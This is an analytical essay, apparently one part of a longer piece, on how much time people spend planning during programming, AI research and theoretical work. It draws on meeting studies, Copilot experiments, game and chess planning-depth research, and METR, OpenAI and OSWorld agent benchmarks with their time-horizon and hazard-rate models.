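Recording a meeting captures people's reasoning without requiring them to think aloud for a study. In *Measuring Cognitive Activities in Software Engineering*, Robillard, d'Astous and colleagues used this method in the late 1990s to study a 19-week software project with four full-time engineers. They filmed technical review meetings, in which a team checks the current state of a design and approves the specifications for the next tasks. Their published figures come from one 25-minute meeting of four people.

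They divided the transcript into episodes, starting a new one whenever the current category no longer fit what someone was saying. This gave 256 episodes, or about one every six seconds. Each code names an activity and its object, and sometimes a criterion. If a reviewer judges a section of the document against the programming guidelines, for example, the code records an evaluation, the section and the guideline. Psychologists then looked for typical sequences of codes and found three main kinds of dialogue:

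| Dialogue | Typical content | Share of time in the three dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronization | Making sure that everyone understands the design the same way | 50% |
| Review | Evaluating the proposed design and justifying it | 25% |
| Elaborating alternatives | Developing a solution that isn't in the document | 25% |

Elaborating alternatives counts as planning, and review arguably does too, since the team was judging a course of action before taking it. On that basis, planning took up between a quarter and half of the dialogue, or at most about 6 to 12 minutes of the meeting.

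The team spent little of this time making decisions. Accepting something made up 16% of the episodes in the discussion but only 5% of the discussion time, most of which went to explaining, developing and justifying ideas. Alternatives tended to come up in sections of the document that had first needed a lot of synchronization. This fits Visser's account, because the team seems to have found new options while trying to understand the existing design.

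Robillard and colleagues warn that data from one meeting can't support a real argument. These shares are also a poor guide to programming, because the four people had met to discuss a design and nobody was writing or running code. Someone working alone doesn't need to synchronize with colleagues, which took up half the meeting. The other half consisted entirely of reviewing and elaborating, and people do more than that during a four-hour programming task.

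### Planning with an AI assistant

AI assistants change when programmers plan as well as how much. A programmer may now see a complete proposal before considering any alternatives. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) divided the time of programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code in the editor, into mental states and activities, with separate categories for verifying suggestions and waiting for them. Programmers spent a large fraction of their time verifying. Some of this verification is probably planning, because a programmer checking a suggestion may also be comparing it with another solution.

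Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) recorded 15 graduate students adding features to an unfamiliar 3,818-line web application. The students had 30 minutes to add one feature without Copilot and then 30 minutes to add a similar one with it. The researchers labeled the videos by whether students were viewing something, writing code, testing, writing a prompt or idle. They had no category for planning, so a student deciding what to do would count as viewing code or as idle.

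With Copilot, students finished the first part of the task in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 tests instead of 4.2. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone used Copilot second. But they didn't understand the code any better. They averaged 7.3 out of 15 on a comprehension test with Copilot and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On questions about what would happen if someone removed a piece of code, which require thinking through the consequences of a change, they earned 50% of the points with Copilot and 57% without it. This difference wasn't significant either. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, so a person can evidently complete such a task without planning the solution.

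Qiao and colleagues also compared the eight students who understood the code best after using Copilot with the other seven. The better group spent 8.2% of their time reading Copilot's answers and 20.6% writing code, compared with 24.0% and 10.7% for the other group. After looking at the task description, the better group went straight to writing code in 7.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the other group. Doing this requires at least a rough idea of what to write, so these students may have planned while reading the instructions. The researchers would have recorded that time as viewing the task.

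According to *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), surveys show that professional developers who use agents often write plans and design documents by hand to keep the agent's work in line with what they want. Aporia, a programming assistant, prompts the programmer to make design decisions and stores each one in a list that both the programmer and the agent can edit. Such lists could give researchers a better record of planning than editor logs do, but they wouldn't show how long a decision took, and some of the recorded planning would exist only because the assistant prompted it.

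### How far ahead do people look?

Researchers rarely try to measure how many steps ahead programmers think. Board games are better suited to this because all the available moves, and where they can lead, are known. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a larger version of tic-tac-toe, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins.

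The researchers inferred how far players looked ahead from the moves they chose:

1. They wrote a program that scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces.
2. The program tries out possible moves and replies, always extending the sequence that currently looks best and dropping moves with poor scores.
3. It adds random errors to the scores and sometimes overlooks a pattern, so that it can make human-like mistakes.
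4. The researchers adjusted the program's settings for each player until its choices matched that player's moves as closely as possible. The player's planning depth is the length of the best sequence the adjusted program finds.

In games between 40 people, the program correctly predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers had set aside for testing. It also predicted, less precisely, how long people took to move and which squares they looked at.

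The program best matched individual players when it searched four to six moves ahead. This includes the opponent's moves, so a depth of six covers only three of the player's own turns. The later moves are also vaguer than the first few. Even so, the estimate is higher than players' own reports and the findings of earlier studies. It may be an overestimate, because the program often continues searching after the choice is clear, while people tend to stop. The estimated depth was lower when a rule made the program stop earlier.

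Players looked further ahead with practice. By the end of five sessions, 30 participants planned about one move deeper on average, even though they were playing faster. Their rating rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, also used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones, depth increased by almost one move between their first 20 games and games 81 to 100.

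Having more time made less difference. Another 30 participants had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their estimated planning depth was about 0.6 moves greater with 20 seconds than with 5, but they didn't play any better. Judging by the model, they overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which canceled out the benefit of looking further ahead. Even with five seconds, the estimated depth was almost five moves, so brief planning isn't necessarily shallow.

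These results bear on an old dispute about whether experts mainly recognize good moves or search further ahead. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) consider the study an important contribution but describe the game as relatively simple. The two explanations are compatible. Stronger players were also better at reconstructing positions from memory, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognizing patterns faster lets these players examine more positions in the same time.

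### Do people think longer where it pays?

In the earlier example of a bug with seven possible causes, reading a log file first was worthwhile only if it saved enough test time. Chess players face a similar choice on every move, because thinking uses up time on their clock. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice across 519 million moves in 12.5 million games from the website Lichess.

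For every position, they had the chess program Stockfish choose a move in two ways: with a search only one move deep, and with a search 15 moves deep, at which it plays better than a grandmaster. The benefit of thinking is

ΔU = U(deep move) − U(shallow move)

where U is the probability of winning after a move, as judged by the deep search. If the deep search finds a move that wins 70% of the time and the shallow search picks one that wins 30% of the time, ΔU is 0.4. In one position from the study, the shallow search uses the queen to take a pawn. The deep search finds that this allows the opponent to sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and offers to trade queens instead. If both searches choose the same move, ΔU is zero.

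Players thought longer when ΔU was higher under all 11 time limits in the data. In games with 60 seconds per player, they took about 0.67 seconds longer on average when ΔU was 0.4 than when it was zero. With 600 seconds per player, the difference was about 6.7 seconds. The relationship was stronger among better players, but Russek and colleagues call that increase modest.

The effect on average thinking time is clear, but you can't infer much about a position from a single long pause. Within a game, the correlation between a player's thinking time and ΔU was only around 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time must have other causes.

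One cause is that players can't know in advance whether thinking will change their choice. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look similar and a closer look could change their ranking. It predicted thinking time better than ΔU did. Players took longer when it was hard to be sure which move was best, even if the shallow search had already found it. Similarly, a developer may spend ten minutes comparing two designs and then go with the first idea. Those ten minutes are still planning, although the finished code wouldn't show them.

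### What this means for programming

I expect the general pattern to hold for programmers. They probably also spend more time on choices where thinking ahead helps, and practice probably lets them look further ahead without taking longer. The depth of four to six moves is much less likely to carry over, because players see the whole board and know exactly what each move does. Van Opheusden and colleagues also say that their model applies only to two-player games without chance.

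Developers in unfamiliar code often can't predict even the next step. Schröer and Koschke cite a study by Piorkowski and colleagues in which half of developers' navigations led to less valuable information than they had expected. These navigations also took almost 40% more effort than expected. If a developer predicts each step correctly half the time, and the errors are independent, a four-step plan would be right about 6% of the time. Planning that far ahead would rarely be worthwhile, although someone who knows the codebase would predict more accurately.

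Unlike a chess player, who can't take back a bad move, a developer can also usually undo an edit within seconds. Developers should therefore look ahead less than chess players on most choices and save their planning for the ones that are hard to reverse, like the first decision about the clinic's database.

### Lower and upper bounds

The meeting study is the only one of these that gives a share for explicit planning talk, which made up a quarter of the dialogue. That share can't serve as a lower bound for programming, because the meeting was about design, but the number of minutes is more useful. A developer who did only as much explicit planning in a four-hour task as the team did in its meeting would spend about 6 minutes on it, or 2.6% of the task. This is a rough assumption rather than a proven minimum, and someone following an installation guide could plan even less.

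Treating all unexplained pauses as planning gives a rough upper bound. Pauses made up 66% of the recorded time in the Pharo editor, which would be 158 minutes of a four-hour task. The logs from the tax software company would give about 56%, or 134 minutes. Developers can also plan while scrolling or away from the computer, so the higher figure isn't a strict limit. But it is probably much too high, because pauses include a lot besides planning.

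Deliberate planning probably takes a time in the lower half of the 6 to 158 minute range for most tasks in unfamiliar code. Xia and colleagues mostly traced long stretches of comprehension to obstacles to reading, and developers who thought aloud while fixing bugs talked mainly about where to look. Neither study measured planning, though, so we can't use them to narrow the range.

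## Do the hours of research work divide in the same way?

Machine-learning researchers spend much of their day as software developers do, writing and repairing code. Their work differs mainly in its experiments. Researchers usually can't predict the result of a training run, and they may wait hours for it. The wait makes it worth thinking carefully before starting a run, but the uncertain result limits how far ahead they can plan.

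### What AI researchers say about their time

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reports on one-hour interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two in open-source projects and one at a start-up, and two were graduate students. Their descriptions of research work include these activities:

| Activity | Example | What the interviews suggest about the time |
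|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Picking an idea for a better model | Little time of its own |
| Writing code | Trying a change to a model's architecture | A lot |
| Debugging | Reproducing an error and finding its cause | A lot; about 70% of coding time by one person's estimate |
| Preparing data | Changing the mix of training texts | Significant effort, according to one person |
| Organizing and watching runs | Checking logs for signs of failure | A lot for people with large experiments; others barely mentioned it |
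| Interpreting results | Working out whether a result confirms the hypothesis | No estimate |

The 70% estimate depends on the researcher's broad definition of debugging, which covers everything after the code first fails to work. If someone writes a first version in 40 minutes and then spends 80 minutes correcting and extending it, debugging takes two-thirds of the time by this definition, even if half of those 80 minutes went into new features.

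The interviewees disagreed even more about implementation. Owen asked how much of their work an AI agent could take over if it could carry out well-defined experiments. One said 60% of their time, and another said hours or days in a project of several months. Two days in a three-month project would be about 3%. The person who said 60% had spent at least a month programming variants of sparse attention, which uses less computation to relate the words in a text to one another. Owen's example of a well-defined experiment also involved sparse attention, so it matched this person's work unusually well.

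Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important. Owen concludes from their descriptions that these activities take little dedicated time, but a lot of planning probably happens during other work. A researcher who runs into a bug while programming an experiment has to guess its cause, think of a way to test the guess and interpret the result, which is a small version of the whole research process. One interviewee thought that good research requires writing unfamiliar code yourself, because it shows you all the decisions you have to make.

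Owen calls the estimates approximate and speculative, and suggests recording researchers' screens to get better ones. Screen recordings would still miss much of the planning, as they did with software developers.

Some of the most important decisions also come before the kind of task that METR times. One interviewee said choosing an uninteresting topic determines how the rest of the project will go. A baseliner doesn't choose a topic, because the task description already gives the question and usually a way to score the answer.

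### Eight hours on a scaling experiment

RE-Bench, METR's collection of research engineering tasks with a fixed eight-hour limit, includes an experiment on scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting a large model's performance from the results of smaller ones. Participants have to choose settings for a large training run and predict its result, but can only do much smaller runs themselves.

The main difficulty is a trade-off between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. A larger model takes more computation per word, so a fixed amount of computation can train it on less text. The best size lies between a small model trained on a lot of text and a large one trained on little, and it changes with the amount of computation available.

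Suppose the final run will use 64 times as much computation as the largest experiment. A participant tests five model sizes at each of three levels of computation (1, 4 and 16 units). The best sizes are 1, 2 and 4 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the best size doubles each time computation quadruples. Computation quadruples three more times to reach the final run, so the predicted best size is 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 million parameters.

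The participant could instead have run all the experiments at the highest level of computation. This would have given a more precise answer for that level, but no information about how the best size changes with computation. To avoid this mistake, the participant has to think ahead to the final calculation. Someone who has fitted scaling laws before would know to vary the amount of computation without having to think it through.

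Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. If noise makes the best size at the highest level look like 3 million parameters instead of 4 million, a straight line through the logarithms of the three results predicts about 16 million for the final run, half the correct size. So once the first results come in, the participant has to decide which to check.

If a run takes one minute per unit of computation and only one run fits on the machine at a time, the eight hours could look like this:

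| Activity | Minutes | What the participant has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the instructions and training code | 60 | Which file to open next |
| Choosing the sizes and levels to test | 20 | Which results the final calculation will need |
| Writing a script for the experiments | 60 | How to record the results |
| Debugging the script | 70 | What to try after each error |
| Waiting for 15 runs | 105 | Nothing |
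| Examining the results and choosing more runs | 25 | Which extra result could change the prediction most |
| Waiting for three more runs at the highest level | 48 | Nothing |
| Writing and running the final calculation | 52 | How much to trust each result |
| Checking the answer | 40 | Whether anything looks implausible |

In this example, which uses invented times, the participant spends 45 minutes (9% of the time) choosing experiments and 153 minutes (32%) waiting for them. Other participants would divide the day differently. But the example shows how most of the time can go into carrying out a choice that took 20 minutes, and how that choice can determine whether nearly two hours of runs are useful.

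A sensible participant would write the final calculation while the first runs are going. That would save 52 minutes, enough for three more runs at the highest level. In an ordinary task, this would shorten the human completion time, but here the task still counts as eight hours and the participant uses the time to get a better answer.

In another RE-Bench task, participants try to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. They can measure a new version soon after writing it, so a poor idea wastes mainly the time it takes to program. Both tasks count as eight hours, but participants have less need to plan a series of experiments in advance for the kernel task than for the scaling experiment.

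### How much people achieved in the eight hours

When METR introduced RE-Bench in 2024, it reported 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. In 24% of the attempts, the expert matched or beat a strong solution that METR had prepared, and in 18% the expert made no measurable improvement on the starting code.

METR also compared the experts with the AI agents of the time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans, but with eight hours the humans were slightly ahead. The best agents' scores shouldn't fall with more time, so the average human score must have more than quadrupled between the second hour and the eighth.

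People therefore gained at least as much per hour in the last six hours as in the first two. If their average score was s after two hours, they had gained s/2 per hour. To finish above 4s, they had to gain more than 3s in the remaining six hours, which is more than s/2 per hour.

A slow start is the most likely reason. Participants have to read the instructions, understand the code and get a first experiment working before their score can rise, much like METR's contractors in an unfamiliar codebase. An important idea in the sixth hour could also produce a late improvement. We can't tell which explanation is right from the average score, because averaging hides one person's sudden jump among other people's gradual gains. Each participant's scores over time would be better evidence, especially with records of which experiment led to each gain.

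### Do tasks of the same length ask for the same work?

OpenAI has begun to measure how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. Its November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), separates the results by estimated human time and by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the main figures:

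| Delegated work | Period | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person two to four hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

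The last two figures can't be read as parts of the 46% because they cover a different period. EconoTimes also gives no task length for either, and monitoring tasks may be shorter than serving tasks.

We estimate that the serving tasks would have to be about 39 times as long as the monitoring tasks for length to explain the drop in success from 79% to 25%. This assumes a slope β of about 0.66 in METR's formula for time horizons. We calculated that slope from the October results, in which success fell from 46% to 35% as task length doubled from the two-to-four-hour band to the four-to-eight-hour band. With a β of 1, as in the earlier example of METR's formula, the serving tasks would still have to be about 11 times as long.

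A factor of 39 seems unlikely, but a factor of 11 is possible, since a monitoring task might take a person 20 minutes and a serving task almost four hours. The slope is also uncertain, because researchers don't delegate tasks at random. If they delegate long tasks only when those tasks look easy for an agent, the two bands will understate how much length matters.

These figures suggest that the type of work matters, but do not prove that tasks of the same length differ. METR's GPT-5 results are better evidence, because the model always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length.

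Monitoring training runs may be easier than its length suggests. Owen's interviewees described it as time-consuming but often repetitive. Someone may spend hours checking logs and make only a few decisions, such as whether to restart a failed run. By contrast, code that serves a model to users has to be fast and work with the rest of the system, so an early design choice can cause problems much later. If both tasks take three hours, writing the serving code probably requires more lookahead.

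The improvement since March is also hard to interpret. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

An earlier OpenAI post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), examines what agents were doing for researchers between January and August. The company sorted the text that agents produced into six phases of research:

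1. Deciding what to work on
2. Designing experiments and systems
3. Building code and datasets
4. Running training and tests
5. Analyzing results
6. Communicating them

In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agents' output. Their output grew in every category over the following months, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring. High-level planning remained a very small part of it.

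This seems to support Owen's finding that planning takes little time, but the amount of text an agent writes is a poor measure of a person's hours. A five-word sentence like "Test the smaller model first" could take an afternoon's thought. Researchers may also make these decisions before they start a conversation with an agent. In the November report, according to The Rundown AI, interviewees criticized the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, so people weren't making all the creative decisions by then.

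Agents needed more help with longer tasks. OpenAI reports that, over six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Interventions to choose an approach would show where the difficult choices are, but some may have only supplied a missing password or repeated the instructions. We would learn more about the work by sorting the interventions by purpose than by counting them.

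OpenAI's researchers also used to spend time getting help with their experiments. Several teams held office hours for this, but attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at fixing problems with the company's internal systems, and one team stopped holding them. Someone who fixes such a problem during a four-hour research task is doing much the same work as a software developer, even if the code is for science.

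### Theoretical work

Theoretical physicists and mathematicians have less to build and rarely wait for training runs, so one might expect thinking to fill nearly all their time. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. It estimates that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI, and that experts in neighboring fields would need much longer.

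One problem asks for the Page time of a particular kind of black hole, a turning point in how information gets out of it. The expected solution has four steps:

1. Find an earlier paper on a similar problem in five dimensions.
2. Adapt its equations to four dimensions.
3. Write a program to solve them, taking care at the end points, where ordinary numerical methods break down.
4. Analyze the solutions and calculate the answer.

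One of the earlier paper's authors took about a day to adapt the original calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimated that other experts would have needed several days, because they would first have had to reconstruct it. Maintainers have the same advantage in their own codebase. A physicist new to the calculation has to find out which equations matter and how they fit together, which takes time even if the solution requires no new idea.

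The third step is programming, which can involve plenty of debugging. Another problem, about air or water flowing over a flat plate, requires a three-dimensional simulation. So theoretical physicists can also have programs to write and wait for. A third problem, about a quantum system of electrons or similar particles, seems to require neither programming nor waiting. The expected solution is to apply a construction from a recent paper and then work out what makes the resulting state unstable.

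These problems probably require fewer decisions than a typical day of theoretical research. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, because researchers can solve them by extending known results with known techniques. Contributors often made them by changing details of a calculation they had already published. An expert still has to do the work accurately, but someone else has chosen the question and shown that the method can answer it.

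In physics, the harder choices often come before the calculation. Researchers have to construct a theory, choose a question to study with it and turn that question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues place the concrete calculation late in this process. An agent using GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers in their test right, but the test begins only after a person has done the earlier work. The same is true of a software task that starts with a precise description of what to build.

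Pure mathematics comes closest to work without tools, and a mathematician can often test an idea in a few lines. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

is always less than 2. An obvious method is to assume this for n terms and show that it remains true after adding the next one. But a sum below 2 could be so close to 2 that the next term pushes it over.

The method works if the mathematician instead proves something stronger, that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n. For one term, the sum and the limit are both 1. To get from n terms to n + 1, the new term must be no larger than the amount by which the limit rises:

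1/(n + 1)² ≤ 1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1))

This is always true, because (n + 1)² is larger than n(n + 1).

A mathematician who chooses the stronger statement at the start has to look ahead to the step where it will help. They can instead try the obvious statement, fail within a minute and notice that the proof needs some room below 2. This second route takes little lookahead, although the whole minute is spent thinking. A day of mathematics could contain hundreds of such attempts, so even a task with no typing or waiting can take a long time without requiring much lookahead.

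A mathematician can also take weeks to rule out a wrong idea, and may see no error message along the way. In that case, choosing which statement to prove first resembles choosing the first experiment in the scaling task. We can't tell from the length of the work alone which kind of day the mathematician had.

### When ideas become cheaper than tests

AI can change how scientists divide their time by speeding up some parts of research more than others. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, but scientists also used AI to develop ideas. They often asked it to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, and typically asked it to refine or evaluate a specific question or idea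 once they had one. If AI makes ideas easier to produce without making tests faster, the bottleneck should move to later stages, such as testing and checking.

This could happen even if testing doesn't get slower. AI may suggest ideas faster than anyone can test them, including many that aren't worth testing. Researchers would then need more time, or better judgment, to choose among them.

Some evidence does point to checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required more scientific expertise. These figures count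 messages, so they leave out the time scientists spent checking answers on their own.

The invented scaling experiment shows how this shift could change a research task. If an agent cut the time spent writing and debugging the script from 130 minutes to 20, the task would take 370 minutes instead of 480. Choosing experiments would rise from 9% to 12% of the time, and waiting for them from 32% to 41%. The participant would face the same choices as before and would still spend most of the time on other things.

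## What do the results of AI agents reveal about the human hours?

AI agents are a useful comparison because they read and type much faster than people and usually don't have to look up how a tool works. If an agent completes a four-hour task without doing most of what a person spent those hours on, the skipped work probably wasn't what made the task hard.

Of the reasons METR's agents are fast, the most informative is that they take fewer actions than people. We can't tell from speed alone whether people spent their hours typing or thinking, since an agent does both faster. But if an agent writes a program in one go, the repeated editing and running that took up a person's afternoon weren't strictly necessary. The agent may still have planned the whole program before writing it, or remembered something similar.

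METR's comparison covers only tasks that agents completed, so it leaves out those where agents failed because they did less. In one task, Kwa and colleagues found that even successful agents typically began by guessing an interface's commands, and opened the local document that explained it only after an error. In another, agents had to read a file with an unknown encoding (the scheme that turns its bytes into characters). They tried one encoding after another and never ran the standard command that would have identified it. People who look such things up first take longer, but part of that time helps them choose better.

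The experiment with scrambled file names shows more clearly that a task can take people longer without being harder for an agent. The meaningless names more than doubled the time people needed, while the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", but the file used the name "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more broadly.

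### How well does human time predict success?

Across METR's whole set of tasks, the time humans take on a task predicts well how often AI models succeed at it. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models and compared it with the logarithm of human completion time, which accounted for 83% of the variation according to one figure in the paper and about 80% according to another.

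The tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, which makes a strong relationship between human time and agent success easier to find. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost all the single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds, on 58% of the HCAST tasks and on 4% of the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. Human time can separate these groups even if it is little help in predicting which of two tasks of similar length an agent will complete.

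On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, length explains little about whether GPT-5 succeeds. METR now runs each agent six times on each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task in this range, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks (2 × 0.5⁶). Instead, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs or failed in all six on about two-thirds of them. Something other than length must have determined most of these outcomes, possibly depth, missing knowledge or an ambiguous instruction.

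Different models also tend to do poorly on the same tasks. After accounting for task length and each model's ability, Kwa and colleagues still found an average correlation of 0.38 between the models' results.

### Messy tasks

To find out what else makes tasks hard, Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 properties they call messiness factors, giving each task one point per factor. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST tasks, each extra point reduced success by roughly 8.1% compared with what the task's length predicted.

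Several of the properties involve thinking ahead, such as whether a weak but qualified person would be fairly likely to make an irreversible mistake in the first half of the task, or whether the agent has to ration something like a limited number of guesses. Others don't necessarily involve it, such as coordinating several processes in real time or working without an automatic way to check the answer. The total score combines all of these, so the 8.1% doesn't measure the effect of depth alone. Kwa and colleagues also chose properties they expected would be hard for current models.

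Two tasks that were especially hard for their length come closer to isolating depth. Both required agents to work out a hidden function, and every test of the function used up a limited resource. As in the scaling experiment, it helps to choose tests with the final answer in mind. Kwa and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of clear feedback, which is also plausible, and two tasks are too few to decide between the explanations.

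Very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make human baselines more expensive. Looking ahead is most valuable when a mistake is hard to undo, so METR's long tasks probably contain fewer decisions that require looking far ahead than equally long work where mistakes are hard to undo.

### Longer tasks outside software

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests whether human time predicts success in general computer work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file a travel expense claim, for example, the agent must read the rules, find receipts in an email account, compare them with bank records and react to a message that arrives midway.

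The agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer. Tasks with an average of 301 to 450 steps made up 18.9% of those that take people under 30 minutes and 42.9% of those that take over two hours. Results followed human time less closely:

| Human time | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

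A task counts as "hard" here if five models averaged below 0.3 out of 1 on it, and "easy" if they averaged above 0.7. Only 11.1% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for agents. These shares are multiples of one ninth, so there may have been as few as nine such short tasks.

Some of the short tasks were hard for agents for reasons unrelated to planning. In one, an advertisement moves around the screen. A person clicks its close button, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the button used to be. The time a person takes does not reflect this difficulty, because people find the task effortless.

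Still, complete success became much rarer as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24% of tasks that took people under 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison finished a task that took people more than 163 minutes. The long tasks did not necessarily require more foresight, however.

### Why a falling success rate doesn't show depth

An agent's success rate can fall with task length even if no decision requires looking ahead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute stays the same however far the agent has come. The minutes are those a person would need. With a 50% time horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

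p = (1/2)^(t/h)

The horizon then works like a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a four-hour horizon completes 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and about 6% of 16-hour tasks.

The invoice job, with its sixty steps of four minutes each, could produce exactly these numbers. Suppose an agent has a 1.15% chance at every step of making a slip that it never notices and that ruins the result. Its chance of getting through sixty steps is 0.9885⁶⁰, or about 50%. But suppose another kind of task contains one deep choice for every four hours of work, and the agent gets each of them right half the time:

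| Human completion time | Easy steps, 98.85% success each | Deep choices, 50% success each | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 60 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 120 | 2 | 25% |
| 16 hours | 240 | 4 | 6% |

The two kinds of task have the same success curve, so the curve can't show which kind METR used.

Ord found that the constant-hazard model fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own formula, even though it estimates only one number per agent instead of two. The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

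People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would imply about 6% at six hours and 0.4% at 12, but the baseliners were still above 20%. (Ord's text gives the predictions as 12.5% and 6.25%, which doesn't follow from the model.) The baseliners may have been better at repairing mistakes, but Ord pointed out that combining people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

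### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which can be written as

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. If k is below 1, the hazard appears to fall as the task goes on. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For a four-hour horizon, these values give:

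| | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 84% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Typical agent (k = 0.6) | 74% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 66% | 50% | 41% | 31% |

A falling hazard would be evidence about depth, because it could mean that the riskiest decisions come early, like how to store bookings in the clinic's database, and that an agent is fairly unlikely to fail once it has made them correctly.

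But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of all tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each task. The agent completes 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, success would fall from 45% to 20%. Success falls more slowly in the mixture because nearly all the eight-hour successes are on easy tasks, not because the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

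Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the first paper, and Zhao (2026) proved it in November in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Zhao's model lets tasks vary in difficulty by any amount, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length. If the slope β in METR's formula is below 1, the same success curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. If the slope is exactly 1, the hazard could still be constant or rising. METR's first paper found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of 1 or less. More data of the same kind wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because it would remain even if the curve were measured perfectly.

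Running an agent on the same task more than once provides the missing information. Suppose an agent completes half of all four-hour tasks. Two runs on the same task will both succeed 50% of the time if the agent always solves the same half, but only 25% of the time if it has an even chance on every task. In Zhao's model with a slope of 0.8, both runs succeed on 33% of four-hour tasks if the hazard falls at the fastest rate the curve allows, 36% if it is constant, and 43% if it rises in proportion to the time worked.

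Zhao cites an earlier finding that all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under independence. In Zhao's own analysis, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in METR's first data release, the results pointed to a hazard that rises over at least part of the task. In the newer release, evidence of a rise depended on where the human times came from. When the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise.

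These results also depend on assumptions that METR's data can't test. One is that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a four-hour task. If it doesn't, an apparent rise may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

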